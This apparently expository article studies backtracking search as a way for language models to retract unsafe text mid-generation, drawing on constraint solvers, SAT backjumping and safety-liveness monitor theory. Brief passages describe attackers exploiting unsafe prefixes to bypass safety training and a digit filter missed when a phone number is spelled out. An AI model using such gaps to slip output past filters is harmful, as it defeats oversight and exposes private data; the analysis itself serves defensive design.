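# Backtracking search as a way for language models to retract unsafe text while generating it, and what can be checked before the text is complete

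## Generating text one token at a time, and searching by trial and undoing

Backtracking is a search method in which a program builds an answer piece by piece, tests each partial answer, and takes back the latest piece when the test fails. Constraint solvers, the programs that schedule factory jobs or fill in sudoku grids, have worked this way since the 1960s. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also build their answers piece by piece, but in ordinary use they never take a piece back. Several research groups have tried to add backtracking to language models, so that when an unfinished answer fails a check, the model returns to an earlier point and writes something else. This is attractive for safety because the model could remove a harmful passage before anyone reads it.

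### How a language model produces text

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. Most English words are a single token, but the German word *Trägheit* takes three. The text generated so far is called the prefix.

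At each step the network takes in the user's prompt and the prefix, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which runs to tens of thousands of entries. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that a token with score u gets

p = exp(u) / (sum of exp(v) over the scores v of all tokens).

Jurafsky and Martin work through an example with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The scores 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A random draw then picks one word according to those probabilities. If it picks "all", the program appends the word and the network computes new scores for the longer text, which give "the" a probability of 0.77. The chance of getting "all the" is the product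 of the two probabilities, about 0.34. The program repeats these steps until the draw picks a special token that marks the end of the text.

A setting called temperature controls how strongly the random choice favours high-scoring tokens. The program divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises the probability to 0.95. Near temperature zero, the model picks the most probable token every time, so if a program sends it back to an earlier prefix, it will write the same text again unless the program forbids the old choice.

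Nothing in this loop removes a token. Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, describe sampling as either appending the chosen token or stopping. A model can write "sorry, ignore the last paragraph", but the paragraph stays in the text. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, call this a fundamental limitation of text generation. They add that every later token depends on the prefix, so a model that has begun an unsafe answer tends to keep producing unsafe text, and attackers exploit this tendency to get around safety training.

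This limit comes from the generation loop, not the network. The network maps any prefix to a set of probabilities, whether the prefix has just been lengthened or shortened. An outside program can therefore delete the last ten tokens and call the network again, and the new input will contain no trace of them.

Diffusion language models are a partial exception. They start from a sequence of blanks or random tokens and refine many positions at once over several rounds, which lets them correct earlier mistakes (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, 2026). But the basic kind that starts from blanks can't change a token it has filled in unless an added step blanks it out again. Google's Gemma Diffusion can change any token in the 256-token block it is working on, then moves on to the next block when that one is done. Left-to-right models remain the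 most common kind, and they need a separate mechanism to take text back.

### Constraint satisfaction and the backtracking loop

*Backtracking Search Algorithms* (van Beek, 2006) defines a constraint satisfaction problem as a set of variables, a finite set of allowed values for each variable, and a set of constraints. Each constraint restricts some of the variables to certain combinations of values, given as a list or a formula. A solution assigns every variable a value so that all the constraints hold. In sudoku, the variables are the 81 cells, the values are the digits 1 to 9, and the constraints forbid repeats in any row, column or box.

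The simplest backtracking algorithm assigns values to the variables one at a time. After each assignment, it tests the constraints whose variables all have values. If a test fails, it tries the next value for the current variable. If no values remain, it returns to the previous variable and tries the next value for that one.

```
search(partial answer):
    if every variable has a value: return the answer
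    for each allowed value of the next variable:
        choose:    add the value to the partial answer
        check:     test the constraints that now apply
        continue:  if all hold, run search on the longer answer
                   and return its solution if it finds one
        undo:      take the value out again
    report failure
```

Undoing the most recent choice first is called chronological backtracking. Better solvers can jump back over several choices at once, or record why they failed so that they don't repeat the failure. On a finite problem, chronological backtracking always finds a solution or proves that there is none, because it skips only partial answers that already break a constraint, and adding more values can't fix a broken constraint.

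### Four queens, worked by hand

The task is to place four queens on a four-by-four board so that no queen attacks another. Queens attack along rows, columns and diagonals. Each row is a variable, and its value is the column of its queen, from 1 to 4. Two queens in rows i and j are compatible if their columns differ and the distance between the columns does not equal the distance between the rows.

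The program puts the first queen in column 1 of row 1. In row 2, that queen attacks column 1 vertically and column 2 diagonally, so the program puts the second queen in column 3. Row 3 then has no safe square, because the two queens attack columns 1 and 3 vertically and the second queen attacks columns 2 and 4 diagonally. The program removes the second queen and tries it in column 4 of row 2.

With the first two queens in columns 1 and 4, the program places a queen in row 3 at column 2, the only free square. Row 4 then has no free square, because columns 1, 2 and 4 already have queens and column 3 is diagonal to the queen in row 3. The program removes that queen and tries columns 3 and 4 in row 3, but the queen in row 2 attacks both. It goes back to row 2, where column 4 was the last option, and so back to row 1.

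Now the first queen moves to column 2. Row 2 allows only column 4, row 3 allows column 1, and in row 4 the program rejects columns 1 and 2 and accepts column 3. The solution is 2, 4, 1, 3.

The program tested 26 placements, counting every square it tried. Lecture slides from the University of Auckland give the number of complete boards with one queen per row as 4⁴ = 256. A program that built those boards in order, and tested each only when it was full, would reach 2, 4, 1, 3 on its 115th board. Backtracking saves work by rejecting many boards at once. When queens in columns 1 and 2 of the first two rows clash, the program skips all sixteen ways of filling the other two rows.

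### The same loop with words in place of queens

For a language model, each position in the text acts as a variable, the tokens in the vocabulary are its possible values, and a safety check serves as the constraints. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) represents every possible reply to a prompt as a tree. Each node has one child for every token in the vocabulary, and each path from the root to a leaf is one complete text, whose probability is the product of the probabilities along the path. Ordinary generation follows a single path down the tree, but with backtracking the model can return to an earlier node and choose a different branch.

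```
text = empty
repeat:
    draw a token from the model, given the prompt and the text,
        leaving out tokens already ruled out at this point
    if no token is left to draw:
        if the text is empty: report failure
        remove the last token, and rule it out at that point
    else if the checker accepts the text with the new token:
        append the token
        if the token marks the end: return the text
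    else:
        rule the token out at this point
```

The main change is the order in which options are tried. The queens program tried the columns from left to right, whereas here the model's probabilities determine which token is tried first, so the accepted text has some chance of also being good prose.

A system called GenCP comes close to this literal translation. *Large Language Model Meets Constraint Propagation* (Bonlarron, De Maria and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with the task of writing a passage without the letter "e". The language model proposes candidates for the next position, and the solver removes those containing an "e" and backtracks if none remain. A single step back is usually enough for this rule, because a forbidden letter can be detected as soon as it appears. Rules about length are harder. In another example from the paper, a sentence must have exactly ten words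 and a fixed number of characters, and only two words and ten characters remain. Many candidates for the ninth word seem acceptable, and the program has to try the pairs to determine which ones leave room for a tenth. GenCP requests 50 candidates at each position in its experiments, so there can be up to 2,500 pairs.

A dead end here is a prefix from which the model finds no continuation that the checker accepts. Van Beek uses the term for any partial answer that leads to no solution. The two definitions are equivalent for a solver that tries every value, but a language model seldom does. A sentence that needs three more characters may well have a good ending that was not among the 50 candidates, in which case the program gets stuck where a more thorough search would have found that ending.

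Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, use a looser procedure. Their program samples a token, appends it and calls the checker. If the checker rejects the text, the program erases the last B tokens, replaces them with the model's most probable token at each position, and resumes sampling. It uses the most probable tokens because their experiments suggested that unusual prefixes lead the model into mistakes. The program can erase at most Q times, which limits the extra writing to Q times B tokens. It lacks the solver's guarantee because it keeps no record of what it has tried, so it can repeat an error, and because after Q erasures it stops checking and lets the model finish.

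### Where text differs from a chessboard

The queens program can never go deeper than row 4, but a text has no fixed length because it ends only when the model draws the end token. GenCP therefore creates new variables as the sentence grows. Botta and colleagues and Nazeri and colleagues both impose a maximum length, which makes the tree finite, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 and a limit of 100 tokens it still has about 10⁴⁷⁰ leaves, too many for any program to search. If a search over text ends without finding an acceptable answer, that doesn't prove that none exists. This is less of a problem for safety, because a short refusal is nearly always acceptable and a program can go back to the beginning and write one.

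A solver can move a queen as often as it needs to because nobody sees the board until the end, but chatbots often show their text as they write it. In its developer guide, OpenAI describes this option, called streaming, as a way to start displaying or processing the beginning of an output while the model is still generating the rest. Release is the moment when text or an action leaves the system and reaches a user or another program. Retraction, the removal of generated text from the answer, can happen before or after release, but it works like taking a queen off the board only if it happens before. After release, the user may have already read the instructions, or the other program may have carried them out. OpenAI also warns in the guide that partial outputs may be harder to evaluate, and the moderation scores it offers alongside a response arrive only once the full output exists.

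The remaining difference is in the constraint. Subtraction is enough to check whether two queens attack each other, but there is seldom a formula for whether a text is unsafe, and Nazeri and colleagues say that nobody can feasibly list all the harmful texts. Instead of a list, they use an oracle, which is any procedure that labels a text harmful or harmless, such as a blacklist of words, a trained classifier (often another language model), or a human moderator. An incremental checker is a procedure of this kind that judges each prefix before the text is complete, and its judgments can be wrong.

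### Viable prefixes, bad prefixes and the checker's two errors

To tell whether a checker is wrong about an unfinished text, we need to define the correct result. Bhat and colleagues do this for grammars. A prefix w is viable if some continuation u makes w followed by u an acceptable complete text. In their example, a grammar of sums with brackets, "1+" is viable because it can be completed as "1+2". The prefix "1)" is a bad prefix, since no continuation can supply the missing opening bracket.

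The definition carries over to safety. Take an assistant at a clinic that must not give out patients' phone numbers:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Viable prefix | At least one continuation makes an acceptable text | "You can reach Ms Lee", which may go on "through the front desk" |
| Bad prefix | No continuation makes an acceptable text | "You can reach Ms Lee at 555-0142" |
| False alarm | The checker rejects a viable prefix | A nervous classifier stops the answer at "You can reach Ms Lee" |
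| Miss | The checker accepts a bad prefix | A filter that looks for digits passes the same number spelled out in words |

*ChopChop* (2025), a framework for constraining what language models write, uses two older computer science terms for checkers that avoid one error or the other. A checker is sound if every prefix it accepts is viable, so it never misses one that isn't viable. It is complete if it accepts every viable prefix, so it never raises a false alarm.

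By this standard, the test in the queens puzzle often fails to detect bad prefixes. The puzzle has two solutions, 2, 4, 1, 3 and its mirror image 3, 1, 4, 2, so a first queen in column 1 is already a bad prefix. The test accepted it, along with the bad prefixes 1, 3 and 1, 4 and 1, 4, 2, for a total of four misses and no false alarms. A test without misses would have rejected column 1 immediately, and the program would never have had to remove more than the queen it had just placed.

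Backtracking makes up for misses like these because a later test exposes them, when the board fills up and row 4 has no free square. No later test exposes the phone number spelled out in words, so if the filter never detects it, the program never goes back to remove it. False alarms make the program throw away text that was fine. Zhang and colleagues saw this in models they had trained to retract, which sometimes discarded a safe beginning and started over. In that case, the main harm was delay. But if a checker raises false alarms on every route to a useful answer, the program can only refuse or return nothing.

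## How far constraint solvers back up after a failure

When a check fails, a search program has to undo some of its earlier choices. The queens program took back one queen at a time, which takes little time on a board with four rows. In larger problems, the mistake can be hundreds of choices before the failed check. People who write solvers for logical formulas have worked on how far to back up since the 1990s, and they have revised their answer at least once.

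### Satisfiability and the DPLL procedure

The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes a logical formula true. Solvers usually take the formula as a list of clauses. A clause joins literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. A solution must make at least one literal true in every clause.

Suppose an organiser has to plan a meeting. The variable M is true if the meeting is on Monday and false if it is on Tuesday. Nine yes/no questions about the menu come next. Then L is true for the large room and false for the small one, and A is true for the morning and false for the afternoon. On Tuesday everything is free, but on Monday both rooms are busy all day, which takes four clauses to express:

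- not M, or not L, or not A (the large room is busy on Monday morning)
- not M, or not L, or A (the large room is busy on Monday afternoon)
- not M, or L, or not A (the small room is busy on Monday morning)
- not M, or L, or A (the small room is busy on Monday afternoon)

Monday therefore cannot work, whatever the menu. A program that assigns the variables in this order, tries "true" first and tests a clause only when all its variables have values will choose Monday, answer yes to all nine menu questions, and then fail on each of the four combinations of room and time. Chronological backtracking returns the program to the ninth menu question, where it changes the answer and fails on the same four combinations again. Nine yes/no questions allow 2⁹ = 512 menus, so the program tries all 512 and fails 4 × 512 = 2,048 times before it tries anything other than Monday. With twenty menu questions,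 it would try more than a million menus.

The DPLL procedure, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, adds a step called unit propagation. If all but one of the literals in a clause are false and the last has no value yet, that literal must be true, so the solver sets it. This may leave other clauses with only one unassigned literal and the rest false, so the solver repeats the step until nothing more follows or every literal in some clause is false. The second case is called a conflict, and it makes the solver backtrack chronologically. According to the *Handbook of Satisfiability*, the solver can declare the formula unsolvable once both values of the first choice have failed.

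Propagation can catch a mistake early. If the building had only one room, the clauses would be "not M, or not A" and "not M, or A". Choosing Monday would force A to be false through the first clause and violate the second, before the solver reached the menu questions. With two rooms, propagation doesn't catch the mistake that early, because each clause still has two open literals after the solver chooses Monday. The solver goes on to choose a menu and then the large room, at which point the first clause forces the afternoon and the second clause fails. With propagation, the solver fails twice per menu instead of four times, or 1,024 times in total.

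According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, DPLL discards the work that showed a partial assignment to be bad, so it revisits other bad assignments that fail for the same underlying reason.

### Tracing a conflict to its causes

In conflict-driven clause learning, whenever propagation forces a value, the solver records which clause forced it. After a conflict, the solver follows these records backwards.

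In the meeting example, the first conflict breaks the clause "not M, or not L, or A". The clause "not M, or not L, or not A" had forced A to be false. Whatever value A takes, one of these two clauses requires "not M, or not L", so the solver can add that as a new clause. The new clause means that no Monday meeting can be in the large room. It leaves out the menu questions because they don't appear in any of the clauses in the chain.

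The solver gives each free choice a number, called its decision level. Monday is level 1, the menu questions are levels 2 to 10 and the room is level 11. A forced value gets the highest level among the values that forced it. In general, the solver traces the causes of a conflict backwards until the new clause has exactly one literal from the level of the conflict, then returns to the second-highest level in that clause, which is level 1 here. Jumping back over several choices is called backjumping, and here it removes all nine menu answers in one step.

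The new clause forces the small room. The third clause then forces the afternoon, the fourth clause fails, and a second analysis yields the clause "not M". That clause contains no other choice, so the solver goes back to the start and sets the meeting for Tuesday. It has failed twice, compared with 1,024 times for DPLL.

### Why some solvers returned to small steps

Every modern solver of this kind had used backjumping since the first, GRASP, appeared in the 1990s. Nadel and Ryvchin (2018), in *Chronological Backtracking*, argued that it is "not always helpful". They imagine a formula with two unrelated parts, a satisfiable one with ten million variables and a tiny one containing the clauses "c, or not b" and "c, or b". A typical solver satisfies the large part first, then tries c as false, finds a conflict and learns that c must be true. Because this new clause involves no other choice,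 backjumping returns the solver to the beginning and erases all ten million values. The solver then sets them again, one by one, to what they were before. A solver that undid only the last choice would set c to true and finish.

The example is artificial, but Nadel and Ryvchin say that solvers also undo assignments and then make almost the same ones again on real problems. They add that backjumping can discard good choices just because those choices played no part in the latest conflict.

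The rule has two thresholds, C and T. For the first C conflicts, the solver always backjumps, because the scores that determine the next variable are nearly random at first and a solver that jumps back then is less likely to repeat the same choices. After those conflicts, the solver compares the level just before the conflict with the level that backjumping would choose. If the gap is larger than T, it backs up only to the level just before the conflict.

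Nadel and Ryvchin tested the rule in Maple_LCM_Dist, the winner of the main track of the 2017 SAT Competition, on that competition's problems and with a limit of 30 minutes each. They counted only problems that at least one version solved:

| Setting | Satisfiable problems left unsolved | Unsatisfiable problems left unsolved | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always backjump | 13 | 6 | 108,417 |
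| T = 100, C = 4,000 | 13 | 3 | 103,881 |
| T = 100, C = 3,000 | 11 | 5 | 107,396 |
| T = 100, C = 5,000 | 16 | 2 | 111,798 |
| T = 90, C = 4,000 | 20 | 4 | 111,963 |
| T = 110, C = 4,000 | 12 | 6 | 101,739 |

The best setting solved three more problems and saved about 4% of the time, a small gain that depended on the thresholds. With T at 90 instead of 100, the solver solved five fewer problems than ordinary backjumping. The improvement was more consistent on unsatisfiable problems, where every setting but one solved more than the original solver, and that one solved the same number.

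The results were also more stable for Open-WBO, a solver for the related task of satisfying as many clauses as possible. With T at 75 and C at 250, it solved 644 problems, compared with 639 for the original version. The four neighbouring settings that Nadel and Ryvchin report all beat the original too. Open-WBO became much faster on ten families of problems and much slower on three.

A version of Maple with chronological backtracking won the 2018 competition. Möhle and Biere (2019), in *Combining Conflict-Driven Clause Learning and Chronological Backtracking for Propositional Model Counting*, report a stronger test from their earlier work, in which the solver backtracked chronologically after every conflict and its performance did not significantly degrade. They also proved that the method remains correct, although it breaks three of the five rules they had identified for a solver's internal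 records. A learned clause can force its new value at any level from the backjump target up to the level just before the conflict, so the solver can stop anywhere in that range.

The meeting example shows why small backward steps can add little work. After the first conflict, the solver takes back only the room and keeps the menu. The learned clause still forces the small room, which leads to the second conflict, and the solver still learns "not M". In these solvers, a chronological step goes back to just before the latest choice involved in the conflict. The second conflict involves only Monday, so the solver skips the menu and returns to the start. It fails twice, as it did with backjumping. Clause learning reduces the failures from 1,024 to two, regardless of the length of the first jump.

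Backing up in small steps has other uses. When parallel solvers share learned clauses, a clause from another solver can force a solver to back up in the middle of its work. Pollitt (2024) points out in a master's thesis that chronological backtracking makes backing up optional in this case. Möhle and Biere wanted chronological backtracking for counting all the solutions of a formula, because a solver that jumps back may find solutions it has already counted.

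### Keeping more of the work

Backing up in small steps leaves a solver's records out of order. In the meeting example, "small room" now comes after nine menu answers although it depends only on Monday. The solver can then miss that an early choice already forces a value it set later for another reason. Older methods either repeat part of the propagation after each step back or correct the records as soon as they find such a case. *Lazy Reimplication in Chronological Backtracking* (Coutelier, Fleury and Kovács, 2024) describes a solver that only notes the clause that forces the value. If the solver later removes the value while the early choice still stands, it uses the note to restore the value.

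The lazy method reduced the number of propagations on random formulas in the experimental solver NapSAT. It made little difference in CaDiCaL, an established solver that backs up in small steps when it would otherwise jump back more than 100 levels. Six versions of CaDiCaL with different ways of backing up solved between 242 and 248 of the 2023 competition problems. Pure backjumping solved 247, and the lazy method solved at most 246.

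Chronological backtracking still gave an improvement on the 2018 problems. Coutelier and colleagues suspect that it helps most when a solver chooses its variables badly and finds conflicts late, for example at level 500 when it could have found them at level 1. Solvers seem to have chosen badly more often on the 2018 problems. Coutelier and colleagues did not test this intuition separately.

Coutelier, Hader and Kovács (2026), in *Generalizing CDCL with Graph Backtracking*, go further and drop the rule that later choices must be undone first. Their solver tracks which values depend on which choices. After a conflict, it can undo one of the choices involved, together with everything that followed from it, and keep the rest. Users can assign weights to the values they would most like to keep. In the meeting example, the first conflict involves Monday and the large room. The solver could undo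 Monday and keep the large room and the complete menu. The learned clause would then force Tuesday after a single failure.

The test used 1,000 problems that each required colouring a network of 650 points with three colours so that no two linked points had the same colour. The best version needed 47% fewer propagations than backjumping and took about 30% less time. The basic version needed 40% fewer propagations but took only 3% less time, because tracking the dependencies also takes time.

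Graph backtracking lost its advantage when the solvers could restart, which meant occasionally dropping all current choices but keeping the learned clauses. Basic graph backtracking then took 45% longer than backjumping. With each timeout counted as twice the two-hour limit, the best graph version averaged 300 seconds per problem without restarts. Backjumping with restarts averaged 219 seconds, and chronological backtracking with restarts averaged 182, the best result in the comparison. These figures come from one type of problem and an experimental solver that lacked many of the usual refinements, so they are weak evidence about industrial use.

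Keeping more values after a conflict can also lead to more conflicts. Coutelier and colleagues replayed 2.9 million conflicts from cvc5, a solver that combines logic with theories such as arithmetic. Among the conflicts that required the most undoing, graph backtracking removed 300 values on average and backjumping removed 406. But graph backtracking ran into 2.6 conflicts on average before it could make its next choice, compared with 1.8 for backjumping, because the values it had kept led to further contradictions.

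### What carries over to text

A solver can find the cause of a conflict because its constraints are explicit and it records why each value was forced. A safety classifier gives a single score for the whole prefix, and a score of 0.93 for "harmful" doesn't identify the words responsible, let alone the earlier choice that led the model to write them.

A program could look for the cause by scoring shorter and shorter prefixes until the classifier accepts one. But this only finds the point where the harm became visible. In the meeting example, the same method would identify the room as the cause, because every partial plan up to the ninth menu answer passes all the tests.

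In text, a failure can be detected long after the choice that caused it. A set of instructions might read like ordinary chemistry for 300 tokens and become recognisable as unsafe only when it names the product. If the model had two plausible tokens at each of those positions, chronological backtracking could go through about 10⁹⁰ versions before it reached the decision to write the instructions at all. Solvers can often shorten such gaps by choosing which variable to assign next, for example by settling the room before the menu, but a model that writes from left to right has to take the positions in order.

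Going back too little can also help harmful text get past the checker. Suppose the clinic's assistant has written "Sure, Ms Lee's home number is" and a filter that looks for digits rejects the next token, "5". The program removes that token and samples another, and the model may well produce "five", which the filter accepts. The program needed to undo the "Sure" at the beginning, but taking back one token at a time makes it try every wording of the phone number first.

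The success of chronological backtracking in modern solvers is therefore poor evidence for using it on text. Nadel and Ryvchin's rule takes the smallest step when the cause lies furthest back, and this works because the solver keeps the learned clause, which blocks the same failure. The simplest record a text program can keep is a list of forbidden prefixes, each of which rules out only the texts that begin with exactly those words. In the meeting example, a forbidden prefix would exclude Monday with one menu and leave 511 others to try, whereas the learned clause excludes all 512. Without something like a learned clause, a language model that backtracks token by token is closer to the program that failed 2,048 times.

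Going back too far discards acceptable text. If the last 20 tokens of a 400-token answer are harmful, starting over means replacing 380 acceptable tokens, with one run of the network for each. A constraint solver that jumps back too far can restore its old values quickly and rarely runs into new conflicts as it does so. But a language model sampling at an ordinary temperature will probably write something different, which may be worse than the original or trigger a new rejection.

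Graph backtracking would avoid this waste, but it relies on knowing which values are independent of the mistake. That information isn't available for text, because a language model chooses each token based on all the tokens before it. A program could delete the second paragraph of an answer and keep the third, but the third might refer to something in the deleted paragraph.

A program that hasn't identified the cause of a failure can't calculate how far back it needs to go. Botta and colleagues fix the distance at B tokens, which leaves the cause in place if it lies further back. Other programs choose the distance at random or discard the whole answer.

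## Which properties can be judged on unfinished text

A program can backtrack only after a checker rejects something, and the checker can't detect violations of some requirements until the text is nearly complete. For example, it can detect a banned phrase as soon as the phrase appears, even in the first line, but it can't reject an answer for omitting a required warning until the answer ends or has too little room left for the warning. Computer scientists worked out this difference decades ago for programs that may run forever, and their results need some changes to apply to text with a length limit.

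### Safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, describe a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. If a program stops, they repeat its last state forever. A property is a set of runs, namely those that meet some requirement. A safety property forbids a "bad thing", such as two processes entering a section of code that only one may use at a time. Formally, P is a safety property if

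for every run σ outside P, there is a number i such that the first i states of σ, followed by any continuation at all, form a run outside P.

A violation of a safety property must happen at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can make up for it. If it happens at state i, the first i states are a bad prefix. The violation need not be harmful. For example, "serve requests in the order they arrive" is also a safety property.

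A liveness property requires a "good thing" to happen eventually, such as the program terminating or every request getting an answer. Formally, every finite sequence of states can be continued into a run that satisfies the property. Such a property has no bad prefixes, so an observer who has seen only part of a run can never report a violation.

For text, let A be the set of acceptable complete texts, each at most N tokens long. The model can stop anywhere, so every prefix is also a possible complete text. The requirement that a text be in A is a safety property if every unacceptable text begins with a bad prefix, meaning one that no continuation, even an empty one, can turn into a text in A. The bad prefix may be the whole text.

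A requirement on finite text is a safety property exactly when cutting any acceptable text short, at any point, leaves an acceptable text. Sets of texts with this feature are called prefix-closed. If some acceptable text has a beginning that would be unacceptable on its own, that beginning violates the requirement but contains no bad prefix, because the acceptable text continues it. The requirement is therefore not a safety property. If every beginning of every acceptable text is acceptable, no continuation can make an unacceptable text acceptable, so every unacceptable text is itself a bad prefix and the requirement is a safety property.

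A prefix is viable under a safety property exactly when it would be acceptable as a complete text. A perfect test for complete texts will therefore produce no misses and no false alarms when run after every token.

The length limit changes liveness more. A text that has reached the limit of N tokens can't be extended, so a liveness property would have to accept every text of that length. "The text contains a warning" is a liveness property if texts can grow forever, but not if they are limited to 500 tokens, because a warning can't be added to a 500-token text that lacks one.

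Most requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties, but Alpern and Schneider proved that each one is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The proof is short for finite text. Let V be the set of viable prefixes. Any beginning of a viable prefix is viable, so V is a safety property. Let L contain every text that is either acceptable or a bad prefix. L is a liveness property because a viable prefix has an acceptable continuation and a bad prefix is already in L. A text in both V and L is viable, so it isn't a bad prefix and must be acceptable. Every acceptable text is in both sets, so A, the set of acceptable texts, is their intersection.

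An incremental checker can therefore enforce V while the model writes, but L needs another test when the model tries to stop. Suppose the clinic's assistant must include a seven-token line with the emergency number in every answer, and answers are limited to 200 tokens. If the model has written 193 tokens without starting the line, the checker must reject every next token except the first one of the line, even if this interrupts a sentence. If the model tries to stop earlier without writing the line, the final test rejects the end token.

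Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, use the same division in a program that calculates bounds on the probability that a model's answer meets a requirement. An arithmetic expression must be complete before a program can compare it with the correct answer, so they suggest accepting every prefix that could still succeed and testing the result when the expression ends.

### What a monitor can enforce

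Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies monitors that prevent violations by watching a program step by step and terminating it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor has no information about what the program would do next or might have done instead, so it has to judge each run by itself and reject a bad run after finitely many steps. It also can't allow a violation that later steps might repair, because the program might stop first. Schneider showed that such monitors can therefore enforce only safety properties.

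A monitor still can't enforce some safety properties by terminating the program. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the printer" is a safety property because a violation can't be undone once ten seconds have passed, but terminating a program doesn't stop the clock. The monitor can enforce the rule if it counts the program's steps instead of seconds. Similarly, a program can enforce a limit of 500 tokens by cutting the text off, but this can't guarantee that the first word arrives within two seconds.

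A backtracking program can make the model generate a different token instead of halting it. Schneider considered a similar monitor, which notifies the monitored program and lets that program substitute another step. Adding this option does not extend the set of enforceable policies. A monitor that always had to request a substitute and could never halt the program would enforce fewer policies, because some sequences leave no permitted next step. In text, such a sequence is a dead end. Under a safety property, the backtracking program can always end the answer at a dead end because the text written so far is acceptable, but stopping there may violate other kinds of requirements.

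Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), showed that a monitor can go beyond safety properties if it can hold actions back. They model such monitors as edit automata, which can suppress an action the program attempts or insert one it did not attempt. An edit automaton can simulate a series of actions until the series turns out to be permitted, and then perform all of them. Databases handle transactions in a similar way.

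A rule that every sentence giving a dose must be followed immediately by one giving the daily maximum is not a safety property, because an acceptable answer becomes unacceptable if it is cut off after the dose. A monitor that can only halt must either release the dose alone or forbid doses altogether. An edit automaton holds back the dose sentence until the next sentence is written, then releases both if the next one gives the maximum and neither if it doesn't. In the latter case, a backtracking program can delete the held sentence and have the model write another.

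For infinite runs, this method works on what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An infinite run satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes do, so on a run that satisfies the property, the monitor always reaches another point at which it can release what it holds. "Every file that the program opens, it later closes" is not a renewal property if the program may keep several files open, because the program could always open a new file before closing the previous one, and the monitor would then wait forever.

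If every run ends, an edit automaton can enforce any requirement that a program can test on complete runs, as long as the empty run is acceptable. The automaton can hold back all output until the run ends, test it once, and release it only if it passes. For text, this means a program can enforce any testable requirement on a single answer if the user is willing to wait for the whole answer.

The method requires actions that the monitor can hold back without anyone noticing. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that sends an email, reads the reply and then does something forbidden with it. The monitor can't hold back the email until it sees how the program uses the reply, because no reply will come until the email is sent. Actions that depend on the time are also a problem, because delaying them may change their effect.

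### Final verdicts and open ones

Researchers in runtime verification, the checking of programs while they run, make the same distinctions. In lecture slides, Leucker (2013) gives three verdicts on an unfinished run: true if every continuation satisfies the requirement, false if none does, and inconclusive otherwise. If an answer must contain a warning, the verdict is inconclusive until the warning appears and true from then on. If an answer must not contain a certain phrase, the verdict starts as inconclusive, then becomes false if the phrase appears or true once too little room remains to write it.

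A property is monitorable, roughly speaking, if a monitor can reach one of the definite verdicts in time. Havelund and Peled (2023), in *Monitorability for Runtime Verification*, note that not every property allows an early verdict. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019), in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, found that the published definitions contradict one another, and replaced them with a scale. At every level, a verdict must rest on a finite prefix, must be final and must be correct. What varies is how often the monitor has to reach one:

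| Level | What the monitor must achieve |
|---|---|
| Informative | It reaches a verdict on at least one run |
| Persistently informative | From every prefix, some continuation leads to a verdict |
| Partially complete | It catches every violation, or it confirms every success |
| Complete | It does both |

"Failure never occurs, and success eventually does" is persistently informative, because a failure at any time would prove a violation. It isn't partially complete, because a run that waits forever for success without failing violates the property, but a monitor can never reject it. Nor can a monitor accept a run that has succeeded, since a failure could still follow. "Recovery occurs only finitely often" is not informative, because every finite prefix could be continued in a way that satisfies the property or in a way that violates it.

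With a length limit of N tokens, every requirement on text is at least persistently informative, because any prefix can grow to N tokens, after which no continuation can change the result. Complete monitoring is still possible only for the trivial requirements that accept all texts or none. Aceto and colleagues prove this by considering the empty run. The program might stop at once, so a complete monitor would have to give a verdict before the first step, and since verdicts are final, that verdict would apply to every run. A text program avoids this problem by treating the end token as a separate event with its own test. Requirements on text differ in how long before the end a violation becomes certain.

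### How hard it is to recognise a bad prefix

That a prefix is bad doesn't mean that a program can find out. The difficulty depends on the kind of rule.

The easiest rules to check are regular patterns, which need only a machine with a fixed number of states. To detect the string "555", the machine only has to track whether the text so far ends in zero, one or two fives. Schneider's example, a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file, takes two states. Deleting in advance every state that cannot lead to acceptance gives what Bhat and colleagues call a pruned machine. A prefix is viable exactly when the pruned machine can read all of it. If there is a length limit, the checker also stores the length of the shortest route from each state to acceptance and compares the current state's value with the number of tokens left.

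A checker with a fixed number of states cannot handle brackets that can be nested to any depth. Rules of this kind form context-free grammars, and checking them requires a parser with a stack, which is a list of the brackets that are still open. In the earlier grammar of sums, the parser needs the stack to determine that a closing bracket may follow "(1" but not "1". If the parser has been pruned in the same way, a prefix is again viable as long as the parser has not got stuck. The limit also applies here, so the prefix "((((1" is bad if only three tokens remain and each of the four missing closing brackets takes one token.

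Rules about what a program does when it runs are harder to check. *AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a half-written C program that divides 16 by a number the user supplies and stores the result at an address that may not exist. No later code can prevent the division by zero or the invalid access. To detect these errors, the system sends logical formulas to an automatic solver, which sometimes returns "unknown".

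For some rules, no solver can correctly judge the viability of every prefix. Suppose a text is acceptable if it consists of a computer program M, a fixed end marker, and then k strokes, and M halts within k steps. A complete text is easy to test by counting the strokes and running M for that many steps. Now take the prefix that consists of M and the marker, without any strokes. Only strokes may follow, so the prefix is viable exactly when M halts within k steps for some k, which means exactly when M halts. A procedure that could judge the viability of every prefix could therefore decide for every program whether it halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

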